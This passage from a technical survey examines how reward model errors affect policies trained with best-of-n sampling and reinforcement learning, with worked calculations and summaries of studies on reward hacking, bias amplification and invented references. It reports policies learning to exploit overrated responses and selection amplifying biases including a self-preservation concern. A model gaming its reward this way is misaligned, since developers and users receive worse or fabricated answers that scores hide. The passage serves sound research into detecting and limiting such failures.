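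In October 2026, Demir, Shen and colleagues, mostly at Meta, separated the harmless part of such a shift from the harmful part in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They took requests for which the user's race or gender should make no difference, such as asking for cooking instructions, and wrote each in two versions that differed only in a word like "white" or "Black." They sampled 16 responses to each version, scored every response under both, and kept only those that did not mention the user's race or gender. The same response scored higher under the white version 69.0% of the time and under the male version 73.8% of the time.

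The size of the advantage depended on which version of the prompt had produced the response:

| | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written for the white or male version | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Responses written for the Black or female version | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Constant preference (average of the two) | about 0.24 | about 0.24 |
| Bonus for matching the prompt (half the difference) | about 0.09 | about 0.15 |

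The researchers used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each response only with others drawn for the same prompt, so the constant preference has no effect on training. The bonus still affects training because it changes which responses score higher than the others. Under the female version, for instance, the reward model slightly favored the kind of answer that the policy tends to write for women.

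The bonus was small, but the policy learned from it. Demir and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that didn't mention people. At that point, its answers to the two versions received nearly the same scores. After ordinary GRPO training, the answers were more helpful but also differed more from each other. The policy's yes-or-no decisions about people of different groups diverged too. Four modified training objectives slowed this change, but none prevented it.

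The bias measurement used the Qwen version of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, which had the sixth-best average on RewardBench 2. None of the benchmark's six domains tests for this kind of bias.

A reward model can also favor some people's opinions over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven older reward models to score possible answers to survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of different groups of Americans. Because these scores are for answers to the same question, the differences between them could influence a policy. How closely the scores matched the views of the public as a whole depended mainly on the reward model, but the groups matched best and worst were largely the same for all seven. Replacing one of these models with another would not have helped the groups matched worst, and prompts that asked for a particular group's views did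 not help them either.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

A reward model's low score in a domain is worrying only if a policy optimized against it also does poorly there. Testing this takes a lot of compute because each reward model needs its own round of optimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made the problem manageable with synthetic rewards. They trained ten reward models from the same starting point, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

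For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

(gold reward after optimizing the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after optimizing the gold reward itself − gold reward at the start)

A value of 1 means the proxy did as well as the gold reward. They calculated this for best-of-n and for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and its result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. So accuracy was informative, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy could produce clearly different policies. Quality hardly fell under one gold reward as best-of-n drew more responses, but under another it fell for almost every proxy.

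The researchers repeated the analysis for separate kinds of prompt, asking whether accuracy in one category predicts the result in the same category.

| Category | Rank correlation, best-of-n | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Wen and colleagues found that under best-of-n, the reward model's accuracy on math prompts was by far the best predictor of the policy's math result. Under PPO, it was the worst predictor of the five categories they tried, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted the math result better. They suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, which is reasonable because best-of-n handles each prompt separately while PPO changes one set of parameters that all prompts share. A developer using PPO therefore can't infer the effect of a weak domain directly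 from that domain's score.

For predicting the policy, reward model accuracy was most useful on pairs of a middling and a poor response under best-of-n, but on pairs of a very good and a middling response under PPO, presumably because PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses. A developer would therefore learn little from a benchmark full of obviously bad answers about how a reward model behaves late in training.

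These experiments don't test local errors well, because random label flips damage a reward model more or less everywhere. None of the ten reward models was sound in general but badly wrong in one subdomain, and average accuracy might predict the policy less well for a reward model like that. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores or how much harm each error does, and both matter in reinforcement learning.

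Malik and colleagues tested the same link on real tasks. They drew 16 responses per prompt from one policy, had each of 113 reward models choose among them, and graded the choices on seven benchmarks of math, code, factual knowledge, instruction following and similar skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven benchmarks. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, and a high correlation is easier to get across that range than among the few top models a developer is likely to choose between.

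With PPO, higher benchmark scores went with better policies only up to a point. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with about the same average, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the preference data. One reason may be that the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would leave out any damage a weaker reward model did late in training.

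Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse than that. They had been trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tülu line. Although both descend from the same base model, the mismatch often left the policy no better on the nine tasks, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the effect. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts than the ones used in PPO. This drop is consistent with reward models failing on unfamiliar prompts, but the effect of lineage has no such simple explanation. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

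### The weakest domain or the average

Unlike those two studies, Frick and colleagues asked people what they thought of the resulting policies. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response that the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They then trained the copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so.

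Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and a few unmodified models. The table compares the results with three reward model test scores. The first is agreement with earlier human votes over all prompts. The second is the same agreement in each reward model's worst category out of six (hard, easy, instruction following, coding, math, and pairs of similar responses). The third is accuracy on the code problems with checkable answers.

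| Reward model | Agreement, all prompts | Agreement, worst category | Code problems | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.8% | 68% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62.9% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60.8% | 44% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 58.6% | 74% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 59.3% | 54% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 52% | 1176 |
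| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 55.8% | 59% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 59.0% | 58% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 57.7% | 49% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which means people would prefer it in roughly 56% of direct comparisons between the two.

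Frick and colleagues then asked which summary of the category scores best predicts the Arena score. They put the categories on a common scale and tested every quantile from a reward model's worst category to its best. For nearly every measure they tried, lower quantiles predicted better, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the low end. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak, so the weakest domain limits the policy's performance.

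In the table, agreement in the worst category correlates more strongly with the Arena score (about 0.79) than agreement over all prompts does (about 0.71). With only nine policies, though, a measured correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Much of the pattern also depends on the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had helped to build. Without them, the correlations drop to about 0.48 for the worst category and 0.28 for all prompts. The worst category's correlation is still higher, but seven policies are too few to establish that it is the better predictor.

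Each reward model's agreement was also similar across categories, with its worst category no more than about two points below its overall agreement. So the experiment compared reward models that were slightly better or worse in all categories, and hardly tested what happens when a reward model fails badly in one domain. DPO also makes exploitation less likely than reinforcement learning does, because the reward model scores only responses from the original policy, and never the new kinds of response that the policy learns to write during training.

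The one clear collapse in the table was InternLM2-7B's score on code problems, which was the lowest of the nine and below chance. Yet the policy trained against it came third, contrary to what the weakest-domain idea would predict. InternLM2-7B did better when people judged the code. On coding prompts from Chatbot Arena, it agreed with people's votes 63.5% of the time, the third-highest figure among the nine. Visitors to the site can vote for a program without running it, and most of the training prompts came from their general conversations. A policy trained this way could write programs that people like but that fail their tests, and its Arena score would not reveal the failures.

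## How does best-of-n selection act on a local reward error?

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so in simple cases we can calculate exactly how a local reward error changes the output.

### A rare response that always wins

Return to the question about back pain, and suppose that one answer in a thousand ends with invented journal references. Suppose also that the reward model scores every such answer above every ordinary one. Best-of-n then returns an answer with invented references whenever at least one of the n draws contains them. Write e for the probability that a single draw falls in this overrated region. All n independent draws miss the region with probability (1 − e)^n, so

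P(output comes from the region) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, the result is 1.6% at n = 16, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

This growth is limited because best-of-n can never raise a response's probability more than n-fold, however bad the reward model is. It can return a response only if one of the draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draw. Gui and colleagues give the same limit in terms of score ranks. If a response's rank u is the share of the policy's responses that score lower than it, the rank of the response that best-of-n returns has density n × u^(n−1). This density is never greater than n, while the density for a single random draw is 1 at every rank.

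The limit protects well against a one-in-a-million response, whose probability stays below one in ten thousand at n = 100, but poorly against a one-in-a-hundred response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that best-of-n can't introduce a new kind of response, because everything it returns is a sample from the reference policy.

KL divergence can stay small despite such an increase. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is an upper limit for any prompt. At n = 100 that limit is only 3.6 nats, yet the share of answers with invented references in the example has risen 95-fold.

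### An error that good responses can beat

A reward model that overrates invented references may still give an excellent answer an even higher score. Suppose that every response in the overrated region scores s, and that the scores of ordinary responses follow a standard normal distribution, with F(s) as the share that score below s. Best-of-n returns a response from the region if no draw scores above s and at least one draw lies in the region. The probability that no draw scores above s is (e + (1 − e)F(s))^n. Subtracting the cases in which all n draws are ordinary responses below s gives

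P(output comes from the region) = (e + (1 − e)F(s))^n − ((1 − e)F(s))^n

The table uses e = 0.001 and s = 3. For the last two columns, ordinary responses have a gold reward equal to their score, while responses in the region have a gold reward of either 0 (average for this policy) or −3 (terrible).

| n | Share from the region if it always wins | Share from the region if it scores 3 | Average gold reward, region worth 0 | Average gold reward, region worth −3 |
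|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 550 | 42% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1.7% | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The region's share of selected responses peaks at about 20% near n = 550. It then falls because about 1.35 in a thousand ordinary responses score above 3, so a few thousand draws almost always include one that outscores the region's mistakenly rewarded responses.

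If answers with invented references are otherwise average, the mean gold reward rises with each increase in n in the table, even though a fifth of the outputs at n = 550 contain invented references. A developer who tracked only the mean would see no overoptimization. If answers with invented references are terrible, the mean falls between n = 100 and n = 550 and then recovers.

That recovery contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) that gold reward changes direction at most once as n grows. A result from Gui and colleagues fits the example better. They plot gold reward against score rank and prove that the best-of-n curve can't change direction more times than this plot does. A local error makes the plot change direction twice, since gold reward drops where the region's scores lie and recovers above them.

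These figures depend heavily on s. With s = 2, the region's share peaks at 1.6% near n = 43. With s = 4, it reaches 87% near n = 3,500. The calculation assumes that draws are independent, that every response in the region gets the same score, and that the reward model scores ordinary responses correctly.

The most doubtful assumption is that the policy can always produce a better answer if it draws often enough. On a math problem, no answer is better than a correct one. If the reward model gives all correct answers about the same score and one kind of wrong answer a higher score, then once that wrong answer is drawn, drawing more correct answers will not change the selection.

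### How many draws are too many?

Real errors also vary in size, and then the spread of the scores can matter more than their average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that both kinds of score follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy improves at first and eventually falls toward zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

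n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means are 1 point apart, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. The formula ignores how often the policy answers correctly, so it gives a rough scale for n, not the best value. The same analysis allows for the reverse pattern, in which wrong answers score higher on average but correct ones vary more, so accuracy falls and later recovers as n grows.

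Yano and colleagues looked for these patterns in 2,878 problem-policy pairs, with 10,000 responses each, scored by reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. Correct answers scored higher on average in about 89% of cases. Incorrect answers often had a wider spread of scores, which can lead best-of-n to select them when n is large. Accuracy kept improving with n in some settings and leveled off or declined in others.

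Gui and colleagues studied how the distribution of errors affects gold reward as n grows. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, gold reward never falls. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, gold reward eventually returns to that of a random draw. If errors are normal but larger for bad responses, gold reward can end up below that level. One simulated reward model that failed in this last way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

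A worst-case limit comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure how far the output for one prompt falls short of a good comparison policy. Part of the shortfall shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other part can grow in proportion to

√(n × mean squared error of the reward model)

where the mean is over the reference policy's ordinary responses to that prompt. Quadrupling n can therefore double the damage from reward errors, and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases it does. Those cases put the error on improbable responses that turn up only when n is large. For a given n, the most dangerous responses have a probability of around 1/n. Much rarer ones seldom appear among the draws, and equally large errors on more common ones would raise the mean squared error.

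### A good response with a low score

The opposite error, underrating a good response, is usually less harmful. Suppose one response in a thousand is excellent, with a gold reward of 4, but the reward model gives it a very low score. Best-of-n almost never returns it and picks the best of the other responses. The output is about as good as it would be if the policy couldn't produce the excellent response, and it still improves as n grows.

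The loss is therefore limited to what the missing response would have added. At n = 100, it would have been among the draws 9.5% of the time, and the best ordinary response has an average gold reward of about 2.5. The expected loss is 0.095 × (4 − 2.5), or about 0.14. For an equally rare response that has a gold reward of −3 and is selected whenever it is drawn, the expected loss would be 0.095 × (2.5 + 3), or about 0.52. At n = 1,000, the two losses are about 0.5 and 3.9.

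Underrating good responses is a serious error when the policy has no good substitute for them. On a hard problem, the only correct solutions may be rare and unusual. If the reward model scores them below wrong ones, best-of-n returns a wrong answer even if it draws many correct ones.

### Rare prompts

Best-of-n selects separately for each prompt, so a reward error on Welsh prompts can't change the answer to an English one. But the rarity of Welsh prompts doesn't reduce the harm to a Welsh speaker. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, but this limit doesn't help much here either, because the policy may already give the overrated response often when it gets the rare prompt.

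Suppose that 30% of the policy's answers to the Welsh question about a parking fine are fluent but give the wrong deadline, and that the reward model scores these highest. Best-of-4 then returns a wrong deadline 76% of the time, and best-of-16 99.7% of the time. If 1% of prompts are like this, going from one draw to 16 adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overall error rate, which a modest improvement on the other 99% would hide.

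In a robotics experiment, the average improved in this way while some tasks got worse. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a policy propose n short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulation predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to these predictions, for instance by making the arm respond too strongly to commands.

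Across 60 task cases, the robot's safe completion rate rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. With accurate predictions, it would have reached 49.8%. But on one group of human-safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed a strong effect, and each figure comes from only 50 runs, so the drop could partly be chance.

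Their comparison of individual decisions is more convincing, because it used the same saved situations and candidates at every n. They added random errors to the predicted positions of objects and used a rule that never chose a movement predicted to be unsafe. The rule still made 95 unsafe decisions at n = 5 and 161 at n = 75, because more draws gave it more chances to choose an unsafe movement that was predicted to be safe.

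### Experiments with language models

Khalaf and colleagues tested best-of-n on a local reward error that they created themselves. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and set the gold reward equal to the proxy reward, except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower gold reward. When the error covered the top 5% of responses, best-of-n selected one of them about half the time at n = 14 and 92% of the time at n = 50. Gold reward rose and then collapsed as n grew. From about n = 50, a softer rule that sometimes chose a lower-scoring response achieved 10% more gold reward than best-of-n, provided the researchers tuned it using the gold reward.

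Natural reward errors can have equally large effects. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n with up to 512 draws, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
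| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The reward model ranked a long, step-by-step wrong answer first out of 1,000 on one GSM8K problem and a short correct answer 976th on another. Yu and colleagues attribute such errors to a preference for detailed answers, and they reduced the decline by lowering the scores of unusual responses. Huang and colleagues had found the same rise and fall on GSM8K with the same reward model and several policies.

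Gui and colleagues report the number of draws at which accuracy peaked. The table shows the clearest declines they found and one that could be due to chance. They tried up to 32 draws on code and 256 on math.

| Task | Reward model | Best n | Loss by the largest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Code | Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| Code | Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
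| Code | Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Math, answers without the questions | Tülu 3 8B | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Math, questions and answers | Tülu 3 8B | 64 | 0.5 points |

When the best n is 1, any selection makes the output worse than a random draw. The code results come from a test of 13 reward models on five tasks, where such failures were uncommon. Of the 65 combinations, only six had fewer correct answers than average in the top eighth of scores, and all six were in code.

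These failures were also fairly easy to detect, since ordinary ranking accuracy, measured separately for each combination, predicted where limiting n would help almost as well as a measure based only on the top scores did. The code results are therefore good evidence that a weak domain can make best-of-n harmful, but weak evidence for defects that ordinary accuracy would miss. The math result with missing questions is also inconclusive. When the researchers kept the usual prompt format and only masked the question, the decline was no longer statistically significant, so the reward model may have failed because of the unusual format.

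### A bias that the reward model does not share

In all of these cases, the reward model overrates something. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, May 2026) showed that best-of-n can amplify a bias even when the reward model slightly penalizes it.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to link a harmless word, "AI," to quality. When a prompt contained "can you," about half of the policy's answers were good and mentioned "AI," while the rest were worse and did not. The researchers then tested four public reward models on pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the word. All four tended to score the answer without it higher. Yet when these reward models selected the best of n answers from the policy, the share of selected answers that mentioned "AI" rose with n, because the better answers were the ones that contained the word.

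Hahm and colleagues also trained reward models on rankings of the policy's own answers, and these did learn to favor the word "AI". With such a reward model, the share of answers containing the word rose from 20% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 16. In another version, the policy linked the word to quality on every prompt. The last column of the table shows what the basic formula would give if every answer with the word outscored every answer without it.

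| n | Measured share with "AI" | 1 − (1 − 0.454)^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The measured shares are not far below that limit. Even when answers with the word were only slightly better, their share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% by n = 16, but it did not rise when the two kinds of answer were about equally good. In separate tests, selection also amplified nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and a concern for self-preservation.

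The researchers deliberately linked bias to quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. If it does, testing the reward model on matched pairs would not reveal the problem. A developer would have to compare the answers that best-of-n selects with the policy's ordinary answers and look for traits that are more common in the selected answers.

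## How does reinforcement learning act on a local reward error?

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update changes the policy that generates the next responses, so small gains compound. An answer style that initially appears in one of every thousand responses can end up in nearly all of them. Whether it does depends mainly on the size of the reward error, the strength of the KL penalty and the length of the run.

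### What the KL penalty allows

It is easiest to start with the policy that training would reach if it could maximize its objective perfectly. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of response y under the optimized policy and the reference policy, and both sums run over all responses. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r(y) − β log(p(y) / q(y)) must have the same value for every response. Solving for p(y) gives the ideal policy that Rafailov and colleagues used:

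p(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the reward model overrates every response in some region by D points. Each of those responses then gains a factor of e^(D/β), and Z rescales all responses equally. The odds of a response from the region are therefore e^(D/β) times what they would be with a correct reward model. If answers with invented references are otherwise as good as the rest, an error of 1 point has these effects:

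| β | Factor e^(1/β) | Final share, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Final share, starting from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | almost 100% | 99.8% |

The error goes from minor to dominant over a narrow range of β. A policy that produced only answers from the one-in-a-thousand region would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference policy. At β = 0.2, the penalty for that divergence is 1.4 points of reward, which exceeds the 1 point the policy gains. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.7 points. Rarity does little to prevent this, since the penalty only doubles for a region a thousand times rarer.

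As with best-of-n, very good responses can sometimes outscore those in the region. If ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution and the one-in-a-thousand region always scores 3, the region's share of the policy's responses peaks at about 8% when β is 1/3, then falls as β shrinks further. If the region scores 4, the peak is 75%. The decline again depends on the doubtful assumption that the policy can always produce a response with a higher score.

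The formula also covers traits that the reward model doesn't score. As β falls, the average amount of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a relation of this kind for reinforcement learning and shows that it is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. The harmless word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment should therefore also spread under reinforcement learning if the better answers are the ones that contain it.

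### Why a prompt's frequency drops out

Training maximizes the average of this objective over all training prompts. If the policy could adjust its answers to each prompt independently, the best answers to one prompt would not depend on any other. A prompt's frequency multiplies both the reward and the penalty in its term, so it does not change which distribution of answers is best. The ideal policy would therefore give the same distribution of answers to a Welsh question whether Welsh made up 0.01% of the prompts or half of them.

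Real training departs from this ideal in two ways. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on English prompts can change its answers to Welsh ones. Training also stops after a limited number of draws. Suppose a run draws eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts. If 0.01% of the prompts are in Welsh, the policy produces only 80 Welsh answers, and the chance that a one-in-a-thousand answer appears among them is 7.7%. If 10% of the prompts are in Welsh, such an answer appears about 80 times.

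### How a rare response gains probability

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradient methods. These methods make a response more probable if it has a positive advantage, meaning that its score exceeds the policy's current average. Shang and colleagues analyze the process for a single prompt, with exact gradients and no KL penalty. In the simplest version, each response has one adjustable parameter, which changes at the rate

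p(y) × (r(y) − average score)

The factor p(y) makes the probability of a rare response grow slowly at first. If a policy has only two possible responses, a rare one that scores 1 and a common one that scores 0, the rare response's probability p grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)². In the table, time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Starting share | Time to gain one percentage point | Time to reach 50% |
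|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 457 | 506 |
| 1 in a million | about 500,000 | about 500,000 |

A response a thousand times rarer needs about a thousand times longer to take over, but only doubles the KL divergence. The takeover is also abrupt. About 90% of the time passes while the one-in-a-thousand response gains its first percentage point of probability, so a developer who checked the policy halfway through would see almost no change.

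Shang and colleagues' result about improbable responses has to be read with this timing in mind. They compare a policy trained on the faulty reward with one trained on the correct reward. The two policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if the initial probability of all wrongly scored responses together is at most

2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest reward error, and B is the length of the longest feature vector describing a response. In the two-response example, B is 1. The distance between the two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of responses.

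The guarantee covers only errors whose initial probability is below a limit, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training continues. With ε at one percentage point and Δ = 1, the guarantee covers an error with an initial probability of 0.1% for only 0.3 units of time. A good response that starts at 10% takes 6.6 units to reach 50%. Over that period, the guarantee covers only errors with an initial probability below about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

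The bound is very pessimistic in this example, where the one-in-a-thousand error stays small for hundreds of units. So rare errors can remain harmless for much longer than the proposition guarantees. But neither the proposition nor the example gives any reason to expect them to remain harmless in a long enough run.

Common responses with decent scores can further delay the policy from reaching a rare error. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy may first concentrate on a common, mediocre response while the rare, highest-scoring one becomes even rarer. If the rare response starts with probability δ, the time to reach it then grows at least as fast as δ^(−14/13). If the mediocre response gets a low score instead, the time grows no faster than 1/δ. They present this as a reason why underrating mediocre responses can help, but the mathematics is the same if the highest-scoring response is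 a bad one. Correct scores for ordinary good answers then delay the policy's shift to the bad response.

The delay may disappear if the two responses have similar features, because raising the probability of one then also raises the probability of the other. An answer with invented references resembles a careful answer that cites real ones, so training that makes the careful answer more likely might also make the invented references more likely.

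### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on training:

| Reward error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy can end up producing it |
| A common bad response scores above average but below the best one | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it for a long time |
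| A response gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average | Benign, unless it is the best response | It loses probability anyway |
| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Benign in a short enough run | It contributes little to the updates |
| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy moves on to better responses sooner |

They used the third row to define a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It works like ranking accuracy but doesn't penalize a misordered pair if the worse response still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. A reward model's harm-aware accuracy therefore depends on the policy.

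To test the measure, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Malik and colleagues found a far stronger link between benchmark scores and best-of-n results. Giving less weight to pairs of improbable responses didn't consistently help, so errors on those responses probably weren't the main reason accuracy predicted the gain so poorly.

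### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but policy gradient methods depend on those differences. If all the responses a policy is likely to produce get nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores among a policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

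(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both gold and proxy reward, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

The researchers tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs from the initial policy and off-policy pairs from an existing dataset. A sixth reward model gave the same rankings as the gold reward but with much smaller gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

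| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

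The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between rewards improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy could raise gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83, with on-policy accuracy at −0.28, and with off-policy accuracy at −0.51.

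Those correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to make the policy learn slowly. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It better supports the narrower claim that a reward model's accuracy on responses from other models is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. Reward models that were accurate off-policy but inaccurate on-policy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

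High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the best gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, since a reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. This might explain part of the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found with PPO.

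If a reward model gave all Welsh answers nearly the same score, training would improve them slowly even if the ranking was perfect.

### How rescaling can enlarge small errors

GRPO, in its usual form, counteracts low variance. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

(score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 3, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If they score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02, the advantages are the same. With only two responses, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

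If one response in a group of G outscores the others and the others tie, its rescaled advantage is √(G − 1), whatever the size of its lead. This is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Rescaling therefore amplifies a tiny reward error but limits the effect of an enormous one.

Rescaling also weakens the KL penalty on prompts where scores are close together. Dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of 0.1 while leaving the penalty alone has roughly the same effect as dividing β by 10. With β = 0.1 and no rescaling, an error of 0.1 points would multiply a region's odds by e, or about 2.7. If the scores for that prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, rescaling increases the factor to about e^10, or roughly 22,000. The factor would change during training because the standard deviation changes with the policy.

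If the small differences reflect real quality, enlarging them helps. A reward model that halves all the reward gaps on Welsh prompts would do no harm under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation would restore them. But if the differences are mostly noise, the policy learns from noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that for a given amount of reward noise, the minimum error in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance.

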